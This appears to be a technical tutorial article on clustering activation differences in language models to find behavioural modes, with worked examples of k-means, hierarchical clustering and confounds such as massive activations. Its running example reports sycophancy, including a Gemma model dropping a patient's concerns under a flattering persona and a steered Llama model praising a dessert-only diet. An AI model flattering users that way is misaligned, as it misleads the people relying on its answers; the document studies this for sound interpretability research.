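# Clustering activation differences to find behavioural modes in language models, and testing whether the clusters are robust

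## Activation differences and the search for behavioural modes

Clustering activation differences is a method in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A researcher gives a language model two versions of a prompt, records the model's internal state under each, and subtracts one state from the other. This gives a vector, a list of numbers that describes how changing the prompt altered the internal state. The researcher repeats this for hundreds of prompts, then uses an algorithm to group similar vectors into clusters.

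Researchers cluster activation differences to find out whether a behaviour with one name, such as refusal or sycophancy (flattering users, or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy), is really several behaviours inside the model. This matters because they often measure or suppress such a behaviour using one average direction in the model's internal states. If the behaviour has several forms, using that average may miss one of them.

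A clustering algorithm can return clusters even when the data have none, so much of the method consists of checking the clusters.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all are transformers, networks that pass a vector for each token through a stack of layers. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

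Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, which depends only on the token itself. Each layer reads from the stream, computes an output and adds it back in, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's stream to another's, which is how a sentence at the top of a prompt can affect the vector at the bottom.

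An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position while it processes text. It may have anywhere from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The individual numbers have no fixed meaning because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look at directions in the space. They usually compare two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they are opposite.

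### From a prompt pair to a difference vector

A prompt pair consists of two prompts that differ only in the condition under study. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used pairs as short as "Love" and "Hate". They recorded the activations for each prompt at the same layer and subtracted one set from the other to get a vector for the contrast in sentiment.

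Pairs in research on sycophancy tend to be longer. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) puts different personas in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, and combines each with the same 948 social situations. In one situation, a respected physician praises a patient, Sarah, for her dedication to her health. Sarah has lingering concerns about her treatment but worries that raising them would spoil the doctor's good opinion of her. The neutral persona is a balanced person who answers honestly and holds to a view they believe is correct, while the flattering persona is an energetic, socially skilled person who will shift position to win approval. The two prompts are otherwise identical.

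Given the prompt with the neutral persona, the model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, wrote a reply that thanked the doctor and then mentioned having a few questions about the treatment plan. With the flattering persona, its reply thanked the doctor and described feeling lucky to have his support, but didn't mention any questions.

The difference vector is the activation under one prompt of the pair minus the activation under the other, at the same layer and token position:

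d = a(flattering) − a(neutral)

Jain and colleagues took both activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins. That token is the same in both prompts, so its embedding cancels in the subtraction. The remainder reflects the persona text, whose influence reached the last position through attention. (The two persona texts differ in length, so some of the remainder may come from the shift in position.)

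The subtraction brings out an effect that is small relative to the rest of the activation. Jain and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between raw activations for two personas in the same situation, and nearly the same figure for one persona in two different situations. Taking the difference removes whatever the two prompts contribute equally, but it does not remove interactions between persona and situation. If a flattering persona shifts the model one way when a doctor is speaking and another way when a friend is speaking, that dependence stays in the difference vectors, and a clustering algorithm may pick it up.

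Two other quantities have similar names but are used to answer different questions. In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They subtracted the activations at the start of the reasoning from those at the end, so the two sets of activations came from the same prompt but different positions in the text. They averaged these differences separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions to get two centroids, and classified each new solution by the nearer centroid. The paper's full title includes the word "clustering", but the labels "correct" and "incorrect" defined the groups in advance, so no algorithm had to discover them.

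The other quantity compares two models on the same text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduces the Activation Difference Lens, which subtracts a model's activations before fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) from its activations afterwards. These differences, averaged over the first few tokens of unrelated web text, were enough to reveal what the fine-tuning had been about. Only prompt-pair differences bear directly on whether a model has several ways of being sycophantic, because they describe how one fixed model responds to a change in its input, whereas fine-tuning differences describe a change in the model's weights.

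### Averaging, and what it conceals

Most researchers who compute difference vectors go on to average them. The mean direction is the average of many difference vectors:

m = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

For matched pairs, the average of the pairwise differences equals the average activation under one condition minus the average under the other. *Selective Steering* (2026) describes this difference in means as the most established way to build a vector for a behaviour. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives a common substitute that doesn't need pairs, subtracting the average activation over a whole dataset from the average over the samples that show the behaviour. This produces a single vector, so there are no pairwise differences to cluster.

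Mean directions are used mainly for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations during generation to change its behaviour. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built a sycophancy vector from many pairs of multiple-choice answers and tried it on Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. In one example, a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal. With the vector added, the model answered that this was a great idea, but with it subtracted, the model answered that it could not recommend such a diet.

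Panickssery and colleagues argue that averaging over hundreds of varied pairs reduces the noise that comes from each pair's particular wording. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) adds a theoretical argument for averaging. If every pair differs by exactly the same vector, the mean recovers that vector, while other common methods often fail to. One of these methods looks for the direction in which the differences vary most, which fails in this case because identical differences do not vary. But the argument assumes that all pairs share one difference, and researchers who look for modes doubt this assumption.

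Suppose half of the difference vectors are (1,0) and the other half are (0,1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), which is 45 degrees from both groups and doesn't match the difference for any pair in the data. Its cosine similarity with every vector is still about 0.71, so a researcher who looked only at that figure might not notice the two groups. When the groups differ in size, the mean represents the smaller one even less well. With 90 vectors at (1,0) and 10 at (0,1), the mean is (0.9, 0.1), about 6 degrees from the large group and 84 degrees from the small one. If two groups of unit vectors are equal in size and point in opposite directions, their mean is zero.

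Difference vectors from real models vary in direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets, each about a different behaviour. Steering pushed the model away from the intended answer on roughly a third of the test samples, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. It worked best where the individual differences pointed the same way as their mean. In the hardest datasets the differences were widely dispersed, and some were at right angles to the mean. A larger sample would not have helped much, because means computed from 200 to 500 samples were already almost identical. A mean direction can therefore be very stable even when it describes few of the individual vectors.

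In an early steering study, Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test seven behaviours on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat. With no system prompt, adding the matching vector raised the probability of the target answer for six behaviours but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.60 for sycophancy. A mixture of modes could produce that result, but so could a poor choice of layer or a test of only 50 questions.

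Scatter in the activation differences is not enough to show that there are modes. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same datasets, Braun (2025) concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly. This would happen if the differences formed several separate clusters, but also if they formed one curved or very noisy cloud.

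### Behavioural modes and four separate claims

A behavioural mode is a distinct way of producing a behaviour, one that differs from other ways both in the model's internals and in its effects. Someone who reports that clustering has revealed modes is making four claims at once:

1. The partition can be reproduced. A partition assigns every vector to exactly one cluster, and much the same partition should come out of a new run or a new sample.
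2. The data are clustered, not continuous. The groups have sparse or empty regions between them.
3. The clusters follow the behaviour, not the wording of the prompts.
4. The clusters have different effects in the model.

Each of these can be true while the next is false, which is why one good score cannot settle the matter.

Clusters can be highly reproducible even when the data has no gaps. If points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10, an algorithm that has to divide them into two compact groups will cut the line near 5, and it will do so again on a fresh sample from the same line. Points at 4.9 and 5.1 then fall into different clusters, even though they are much closer together than points at 0.1 and 4.9, which share a cluster.

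Data can also have real gaps that have nothing to do with behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues used prompts that end in an answer letter, "A" or "B". They could always separate the activations by letter, but could separate them by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. As a standard precaution, researchers randomise which letter goes with the behaviour to keep the letter out of the mean direction, as *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) describes. Half of the difference vectors then contain "A minus B" and half contain "B minus A". These parts cancel in the average, but in a cluster analysis they can produce two well-separated groups that reflect only the letters. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) avoids this problem by reordering the answer options so that both prompts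 in a pair end in the same answer token.

Wording can also matter in subtler ways. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a control experiment with a classifier that used only the words of the model's responses. For Gemma 3 12B, this text classifier reached an AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation) of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on matters of opinion, only 0.01 to 0.03 below a classifier that used activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. When the text alone gives nearly the same separation, separation in the activations is weak evidence that they represent anything beyond wording.

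Clusters that match the behaviour may still have little effect on what the model does. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that directions for different kinds of refusal were geometrically distinct and grouped by category, yet steering along any of them produced almost the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction did affect the style of the refusals, and removing a direction exposed some further differences. Jain and colleagues separated their sycophancy personas perfectly at layer 18 of Gemma 2, but removing the corresponding directions at that layer barely changed the output.

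Establishing the strongest of the four claims does not establish the others. For example, two ends of a continuum can have quite different effects in a model even if no boundary separates them. Calling them separate modes would then be a mistake, but a single average direction would still describe the behaviour poorly.

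## Building prompt pairs and computing the differences

Subtracting one activation from another removes some influences, and only those that remain can produce clusters. Writing each activation as a sum of parts helps show which ones remain.

### What the subtraction removes

Let s stand for a situation, such as the doctor praising his patient, and c for a condition, such as the flattering persona. The activation is then

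a(s, c) = μ + S(s) + C(c) + I(s, c) + e(s, c)

Each term is a vector:

- μ is the average activation over all prompts.
- S(s), the situation term, is the shift that situation s causes on average across conditions.
- C(c), the condition term, is the shift that condition c causes on average across situations.
- I(s, c), the interaction, is the extra shift when a condition affects some situations differently from others.
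- e(s, c) is noise. A model computes the same activation every time it reads the same text, so noise here means the effect of incidental wording, which would change if someone rewrote the prompt without changing its meaning.

Call the baseline, for example the neutral persona, condition 0. Both prompts in a pair contain μ, so it cancels. They also describe the same situation, so S(s) cancels too. This leaves

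d(s, c) = [C(c) − C(0)] + [I(s, c) − I(s, 0)] + [e(s, c) − e(s, 0)]

The first bracket is the condition effect, which is the same for every situation. The second varies with the situation, and the third contains noise from both prompts.

A made-up example for a single number in the activation shows the arithmetic:

| Situation | Flattering | Neutral | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 14.5 | 11.5 | 3 |
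| Friend | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1 |

Under the flattering persona, the activations for the two situations are 7 apart, but the activation differences, 3 for the doctor and 1 for the friend, are only 2 apart. The average difference, 2, is the condition effect. The deviations from it, +1 for the doctor and −1 for the friend, come from the interaction.

Subtraction doubles the variance of the noise if the noise in the two prompts is independent, so it helps only when the situation terms vary more than the noise does. A researcher who has only one wording for each situation and condition also cannot tell interaction from noise. Averaging over several rewordings of each prompt solves this problem, because it shrinks the noise and leaves the interaction in place.

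The situation term cancels only if the situations match. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a mismatch in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. For ten concepts from a steering benchmark, they built one dataset with a natural mix of topics and another in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. They computed each steering vector as the concept's mean activation minus the mean over all concepts. With the skewed data, the vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale up to 2. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583. Matched pairs prevent this problem, but Xenos and colleagues point out that systematic differences in style, formatting or length can remain in matched pairs.

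### Known conditions or one condition

Researchers build these datasets in two main ways, and the choice largely determines what a cluster can mean.

One way to build the pairs is to write one fixed text for each of several known conditions and combine it with every situation, as Jain and colleagues did with their sycophancy personas. Every difference for condition 1 then contains C(1) − C(0), and every difference for condition 2 contains C(2) − C(0). These constants differ because the texts do. If the gap between them is large compared with the interaction and noise, almost any clustering algorithm will return the conditions as its clusters. This shows only that the model's activations differ between texts the researcher wrote to be different.

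Braun provides evidence that the template alone can change a steering vector considerably. He built vectors for the same behaviours from the same questions, using seven prompt formats that differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer itself. Vectors from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Some of that variation arose because he recorded activations at the answer for some formats and just before it for others, but even the formats recorded before the answer had similarities of only 0.32 to 0.44 with each other. Yet no format consistently steered better than the rest, and for many pairs of formats, steering success was correlated above 0.8 across the 36 datasets. A researcher who pooled differences from two of these formats could easily get two clean clusters that reflected the format and had little to do with how the behaviour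 works.

The other way is to use one condition with many situations. Every difference then contains the same C(c) − C(0), and a constant shift cannot separate the differences into groups. Any clusters must therefore come from the interaction or the noise. They could be modes that nobody had named in advance, or they could reflect topic or wording, so they need further checks. If the researcher also rewords the persona text, each rewording adds its own constant, so it's best to use many rewordings and assign them to situations at random.

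This second design is better for discovering modes. The first suits a researcher testing whether a model represents known conditions differently, although comparing the mean activation difference for each condition would test that more directly than clustering. A useful compromise is to write each known condition in several ways. If the rewordings of one condition group together, and apart from those of other conditions, the clusters probably don't depend on one particular wording.

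### The cost of a shared baseline

When a dataset has several conditions, researchers usually subtract the same baseline activation from each condition's activation. The shared baseline makes the differences for one situation resemble each other even when the conditions have nothing in common.

Take three activations, a₀, a₁ and a₂, that are pure noise. They are independent, have mean zero and have the same variance σ² in each of n dimensions. The differences are d₁ = a₁ − a₀ and d₂ = a₂ − a₀, and their dot product is

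d₁ · d₂ = a₁ · a₂ − a₁ · a₀ − a₀ · a₂ + a₀ · a₀

The first three terms average zero because the activations are independent. The last term averages nσ². Each difference has an average squared length of 2nσ² because it contains noise from two activations. The cosine similarity is therefore about nσ² / (2nσ²) = 0.5. With thousands of dimensions, it will be close to 0.5 for nearly every pair.

A cosine of 0.5 would normally look like strong evidence of a shared direction. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) gives a rough idea of the chance level in a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions. The cosine between vectors that neighbouring layers added to the residual stream at unrelated tokens averaged near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.033. On that scale, 0.5 is about 15 standard deviations from chance, although those vectors are layer outputs rather than prompt differences.

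Averaging the baseline over several rewordings weakens the effect. With m rewordings whose noise is independent, the expected cosine in this example falls to 1/(m + 1), or 0.2 with four rewordings. Using a separate rewording of the baseline for each condition removes the shared noise. With either method, every difference for a given situation still contains I(s, 0), the interaction between the baseline and that situation.

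Because of this dependence, all rows for a situation must stay together whenever a researcher splits the data. Suppose three conditions and 948 situations give 2,844 difference vectors, and the researcher clusters a random half and checks the result on the other. If the split is by row, most situations will appear in both halves, which will then share baseline noise and interactions. The clusters will seem to hold up on new data partly because of this overlap. The researcher should assign whole situations to each half, including all their conditions and rewordings. Resampling should also draw whole situations, because this dataset has 948 independent units, not 2,844.

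### Choosing a token position and a layer

Researchers often record activations at the last token of the prompt, where the embeddings usually cancel. But the model hasn't produced any behaviour by then, so the difference may reflect the instruction to flatter more than the act of flattering.

Recording activations at an answer token comes closer to the behaviour, but the answers differ between the two prompts, so their embeddings don't cancel in the subtraction. The model also computes different things at different positions. Braun suggests that his vectors differed so much across formats partly because generating an answer requires different representations from generating the token after it.

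Averaging over many tokens reduces the influence of any one word. Xenos and colleagues average over the whole prompt. When the prompts use personas, the difference then includes the effect of the persona's own words, which have no counterpart in the other prompt. Averaging over response tokens captures the model's activations while it flatters someone, but a flattering reply and an honest one contain different words and often differ in length, so clusters may reflect vocabulary. To avoid this, a researcher can feed the model the same reply under both prompts, so that only the context differs. The differences then describe how the model processes a reply that it might not have written itself.

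Many researchers use a layer near the middle of the model or somewhat later. Braun used layer 13 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat, following earlier work. Xenos and colleagues used layer 15 for Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 for Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Activations in early layers are closer to the wording of the prompt, and those in the last layers are closer to the choice of the next token. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traces some extreme-valued dimensions in the last layer to a tendency to predict frequent words, so differences recorded there may partly measure how strongly each prompt favours common words.

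*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) avoids choosing a single layer by joining the vectors from all layers into one long vector and then reducing its dimensionality. But the norm of the residual stream grows with depth in standard transformers, as *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) explains, so later layers may dominate the joined vector unless the researcher rescales each layer first.

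The researcher should make this choice before looking at the clusters, or make it using situations set aside for that purpose. Someone who tries 32 layers and reports the one with the neatest clusters will tend to find neat clusters even in noise.

### A few dimensions can dominate the distances

Many clustering algorithms use Euclidean distance, which sums the squared differences across all dimensions and so gives large differences a lot of weight. If two vectors differ by 100 in one dimension and by 1 in each of 4,000 others, the first dimension adds 10,000 to the sum and the others add 4,000 in total.

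Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found such dimensions in four earlier language models, GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. One to five "rogue dimensions" dominated both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, especially in later layers. When they removed a single dimension out of 768 in one layer of BERT, the new cosine similarities between tokens explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. Yet setting the rogue dimensions to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the models' predictions. Two vectors can therefore be far apart because of a dimension that has little effect on the output.

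*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a related feature in newer models, in which individual values are thousands of times larger than the median. In Llama 2 7B, these values occurred in two fixed dimensions, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest averaged about 2,557, against a median magnitude of 0.2. Other models, such as Mistral 7B, also had them at later punctuation and at words like "and" or "of". Choosing a middle layer does not avoid them, because in Llama 2 7B they appeared at layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

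Massive activations vary little relative to their size, so when both prompts have one at the recorded token, subtraction cancels much of its value, but the remainder can still be large. Sun and colleagues measured standard deviations of 141 and 83 for the two biggest values in Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for the ordinary values they sampled. If the values in two prompts varied independently, the two dimensions containing the biggest values would account for more than 90% of the squared length of the difference vector.

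A massive activation in only one of the prompts is worse, and small changes in formatting can cause it. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral 7B has massive activations at the first punctuation mark when the text lacks a beginning-of-sequence token. Adding that token moves them to the start. Both prompts in a pair should therefore have the same special tokens and, as far as possible, the same punctuation and line breaks.

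Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced these massive activations to one number in the input to a particular feed-forward network, a component that processes each token separately. When that number is large enough (or small enough, depending on the model), the network's output contains massive activations. If the number crosses this threshold at the recorded token in some situations but not in others, the difference vectors could split into two well-separated groups unrelated to the behaviour.

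These values can also be large enough to cause numerical errors. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that in Gemma 3 they exceed the range of float16, a common 16-bit number format, and become infinite. Subtracting one infinity from another does not give a usable number, so researchers should record activations in a format with a wider range.

Choosing another token position often avoids massive activations, which occur at very few tokens, but rogue dimensions are large at most tokens and will be present almost anywhere. In two Llama 2 models, Sun and colleagues found no overlap between the dimensions with massive activations and those with large values across many tokens. To check for both, the researcher can calculate how much each dimension contributes to the total variance of the difference vectors and, if one or two contribute a large share, repeat the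 clustering without them.

### Centring, scaling and reducing

Several transformations can make the distances more informative, but each one discards something.

Centring means subtracting the average of all difference vectors from each one. It doesn't change Euclidean distances, since every point moves by the same amount, but it can greatly change cosine similarities. For example, if half the vectors are at (1,0) and half are at (0,1), the cosine similarity between the two groups is 0. Centring moves the groups to (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and the cosine similarity becomes −1. Centring helps when a large common component hides smaller differences between groups. But a vector close to the average becomes very short after centring, so its direction is mostly noise.

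Scaling to unit length means dividing each vector by its own length. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* argues that Euclidean distance mixes direction with intensity. Without scaling, strongly flattering and mildly flattering prompts could form separate clusters even if both change the model's activations in the same direction. For unit vectors, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so it depends only on direction. However, scaling also gives a tiny difference, which may be nearly all noise, the same weight as a large one. Scaling before centring gives different results from scaling after it.

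Standardising subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that every dimension has the same variance. It was the most successful remedy for rogue dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel tried. They judged each remedy by how well the similarity of word vectors matched human ratings, and standardising improved the match in all but the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most cases but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions varied too much. Replacing values with their ranks helped in every case, though often less than standardising.

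Standardising can also weaken real clusters. For example, two equal groups might be centred at −10 and +10 in one dimension, each with a standard deviation of 1, while every other dimension is noise with a standard deviation of 1. The gap between the groups is 20 times the spread of a noise dimension. After standardising, it is only about twice that spread, because each dimension is divided by its standard deviation, and the gap itself makes that standard deviation large. Clustering the data both with and without standardising is therefore worthwhile.

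Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Keeping only the first few components removes many small sources of noise and makes clustering faster. However, the directions with the most variance may come from rogue dimensions, topic or prompt length, while a difference between modes may lie in a discarded component. One remedy that Timkey and van Schijndel tested was to remove the top components instead, but the result depended heavily on how many they removed. When testing clusters on a second half of the data, a researcher should compute the components, means and standard deviations from the first half alone, so that information doesn't leak between the halves.

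### Checking agreement with the mean direction

Before clustering, a researcher can take the cosine similarity between each difference vector and the mean direction. These values show how well a single direction describes the data. If nearly all of them are close to 1, there is little variation in direction for clusters to explain.

When the sample is small, comparing each vector with the mean needs a correction, because the vector is part of the mean. For n independent noise vectors of equal length, this overlap alone gives an expected cosine of about 1/√n, which is 0.06 for 250 vectors but 0.32 for 10. Excluding each vector from the mean it is compared with brings the expected cosine back to zero.

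Steering works better when the differences point the same way as their mean. To test this, Braun computed 250 difference vectors from Llama 2 7B Chat for each behaviour and steered the model with their mean on 500 other questions. He measured how much steering raised the model's score for the target answer relative to the other answer. The average agreement between the differences and their mean correlated significantly with the size of the steering effect and with how rarely steering backfired.

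His data on vector lengths show how little the differences agreed in direction. He divided the length of the individual differences by the length of their mean, a ratio that averages 1 when all the vectors point the same way and grows as they cancel out. It was about 2 for the behaviours that were easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest. One divided by the average ratio gives the average cosine with the mean direction, weighted by vector length, so these ratios correspond to cosines of about 0.5 and below 0.25. Even for the easiest behaviours, a typical difference was around 60 degrees from the mean direction. The distribution of lengths had a single peak in every dataset, and its relative spread was similar for easy and hard behaviours, so the difficulty came from the directions.

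That study covered one model from 2023. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the analysis to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, using 38 datasets. The correlation between average agreement and steering success ranged from 0.63 to 0.82. It was still 0.65 after they controlled for the dataset and 0.68 after they controlled for the layer. A signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared length of the mean difference by the variance within the two sets of activations, did slightly better in most models. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that these are correlations on multiple-choice questions and don't show that agreement causes steering to work.

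Activation differences can agree closely because the prompts share a template. In Braun's comparison of seven prompt formats, adding the same instruction or examples to every question made the differences agree more closely but did not make steering more reliable. Across the formats, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of test samples. The repeated text probably gave every difference a large shared component without making the way the model produces the behaviour more uniform.

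A high average cosine can also hide a small mode. In the earlier example, with 90 vectors in one direction and 10 at right angles to them, the average cosine with the mean direction is still about 0.91. A researcher should therefore look at the whole distribution of cosines and examine the prompts with the lowest values. If the data include several known conditions, the researcher should compute the mean direction and check the cosines separately for each condition.

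Low agreement shows that the differences vary in direction, but not that they form clusters. Suppose half of the vectors lie 60 degrees to one side of the mean direction and half lie 60 degrees to the other side. They form two clusters, and every vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the mean. If each vector is instead the mean plus its own random noise, with the noise √3 times as long as the mean, the vectors form a single cloud. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every vector would still have a cosine of about 0.5 with the mean.

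The average cosine between two vectors is about 0.25 in both cases, but the individual cosines are distributed differently. In the single cloud, almost every pair has a cosine close to 0.25, whereas with two groups the cosine is 1 within a group and −0.5 between groups. A histogram of the pairwise cosines would show one peak for the cloud and two for the groups. In real data, noise within the groups can blur the two peaks into one, so a single peak doesn't rule out clusters either.

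## Clustering the differences with k-means and hierarchical methods

A histogram of cosines can hint at groups, but it doesn't assign any difference vector to one. Clustering algorithms make that assignment, and each has its own criterion for what counts as a group. Four made-up difference vectors are enough to work through the main algorithms by hand:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (3, 1.5), d₃ = (0, 1), d₄ = (1.5, 3)

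Suppose the first number measures a shift towards agreeing with the user and the second a shift towards praising them. Then d₁ is weak agreement, d₂ is mostly strong agreement, d₃ is weak praise and d₄ is mostly strong praise. We could split the vectors into two clusters by kind, with d₁ and d₂ together, or by strength, with d₁ and d₃ together.

### k-means

The k-means method divides the data into k clusters, where the researcher chooses k beforehand. Its objective is to minimise the within-cluster sum of squares, which is the total squared Euclidean distance from each point to the centroid of its cluster:

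W = Σⱼ Σᵢ ‖dᵢ − cⱼ‖²

In this formula, cⱼ is the centroid of cluster j, and the inner sum covers the points i in that cluster. Grouping the four vectors by strength puts the centroids at (0.5, 0.5) and (2.25, 2.25) and gives W = 3.25. Grouping them by kind puts the centroids at (2, 0.75) and (0.75, 2) and gives W = 6.25. The other five ways of dividing four points into two clusters all give 5.83 or more, so grouping by strength gives the lowest W.

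With hundreds of points there are far too many partitions to try. The usual shortcut is Lloyd's algorithm, which *Breathing K-Means* (2020) sets out in four steps:

1. Choose k starting centroids, for example k data points picked at random.
2. Assignment: assign each point to its nearest centroid.
3. Update: move each centroid to the average of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

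Neither the assignment step nor the update step can increase W, and the number of partitions is finite, so the algorithm always stops. But as *Recombinator-k-means* (2019) explains, it may stop at a local optimum, a partition that neither step can improve even though a better one exists. This happens in the example if the starting centroids are d₁ and d₃. The vector d₂ is closer to d₁, and d₄ is closer to d₃, so the first assignment groups the vectors by kind. After the update, every vector is still nearest to its own centroid, so the algorithm stops at W = 6.25. Starting from d₂ and d₄ gives the same result, while the other four pairs of starting points lead to 3.25.

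The k-means++ method chooses better starting points. It picks the first at random from the data, then each later one with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest starting point already chosen. In the example, this lowers the chance of ending at 6.25 from 33% to 17%. According to *Improved seeding strategies for k-means and k-GMM* (2025), the software library scikit-learn uses a greedy variant that draws several candidates for each new starting point and keeps the best.

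k-means can reach a poor result even from good starting points. *Local Search k-means++ with Foresight* (2024) shows a dataset on which single runs of k-means++ ended at a poor local optimum, as did runs from random starting points. Researchers therefore restart the algorithm many times and keep the partition with the lowest W. In the example, even with random starting points, ten restarts would all miss the best partition only once in 59,049 attempts. Real data can have many more local optima, but k-means runs quickly on a few hundred vectors, so a hundred restarts take little time.

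### The clusters k-means favours

K-means can return k clusters from any data with at least k distinct points, even if the data contain no natural groups. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, distinguish clustering, which finds natural groups and may leave some points out, from partitioning, which must assign every point to a group. By that definition, k-means is a partitioning method. A low W does not show that the clusters are real either, because the lowest achievable W falls as k grows and reaches zero when every point has its own cluster.

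The objective also favours round clusters of similar size. Each point goes to its nearest centroid, so the boundary between two clusters is a flat surface halfway between their centroids. Cutting a long, thin group in half can lower W considerably, and one end of a curved group may be assigned to a neighbouring cluster.

K-means can easily miss a small behavioural mode for the same reason. For example, 100 points might be spread evenly from 0 to 10, with five more points at 15. Most people would see one large group and one small one. That partition has W ≈ 833, all of it from the large group. Cutting the large group at 5 and adding the five distant points to its upper half gives W ≈ 464, so k-means with k = 2 would split the large group and merge the small one into part of it. A larger k may recover the small group, but it will also cut the large group into more pieces.

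### Agglomerative hierarchical clustering

Agglomerative hierarchical clustering starts with every point in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time until one remains. It works from a distance matrix, a table of the distances between all pairs of points. For the 948 situations in the sycophancy study, one difference vector each would give 448,878 distances. The four example vectors have six, shown here both as Euclidean distance and as cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity:

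| Pair | Euclidean | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ and d₃ | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| d₂ and d₄ | 2.12 | 0.20 |
| d₁ and d₂ | 2.50 | 0.11 |
| d₃ and d₄ | 2.50 | 0.11 |
| d₁ and d₄ | 3.04 | 0.55 |
| d₂ and d₃ | 3.04 | 0.55 |

At each step the algorithm merges the two closest clusters. Once a cluster has more than one point, the researcher needs a rule for its distance to other clusters, called the linkage. *Revisiting Agglomerative Clustering* (2020) gives the common ones:

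- Single linkage takes the smallest distance between a point in one cluster and a point in the other.
- Complete linkage takes the largest such distance.
- Average linkage takes the average of all of them.
- Ward linkage merges the two clusters whose union increases the within-cluster sum of squares the least.

With Euclidean distance, all four linkages merge d₁ with d₃ first, then d₂ with d₄. The two clusters then merge at a distance of 2.50 under single linkage, 2.77 under average linkage and 3.04 under complete linkage. Under Ward linkage, the three merges increase the sum of squares by 1, 2.25 and 6.125. The first two increases add up to 3.25, the value of W for the same partition in k-means.

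On larger datasets the linkages can give very different results. Single linkage would separate the five points at 15 from the 100 others at once, because the gap between the groups is 5 and the gaps inside them are at most 0.1. However, McInnes and Healy point out that it is prone to chaining, in which a few stray points between two groups cause them to merge too early. Complete linkage gives compact clusters, but one distant point can delay a merge. Average linkage depends less on extreme distances, and Ward linkage, like k-means, favours compact clusters of similar size. None of these methods can undo an early merge, a weakness that *Digital Ecosystems* (2009) attributes to decisions based on local patterns.

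### Where to cut the tree

The merges form a tree, usually drawn as a dendrogram. Its leaves are the data points, and the height of each join is the linkage distance between the two clusters merged. Cutting the tree at one height gives a partition. With average linkage and Euclidean distance, any cut between 2.12 and 2.77 divides the four vectors into two clusters.

Researchers may cut the tree at a set height or at whichever height gives the number of clusters they want. *Detecting and Understanding Ambiguity in Visualizations with Role-Playing Vision Language Model Interpretations* (2026) clusters persona descriptions and cuts the tree at the median pairwise distance. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) uses dynamic tree cutting, which can cut branches at different heights and leave some points unassigned.

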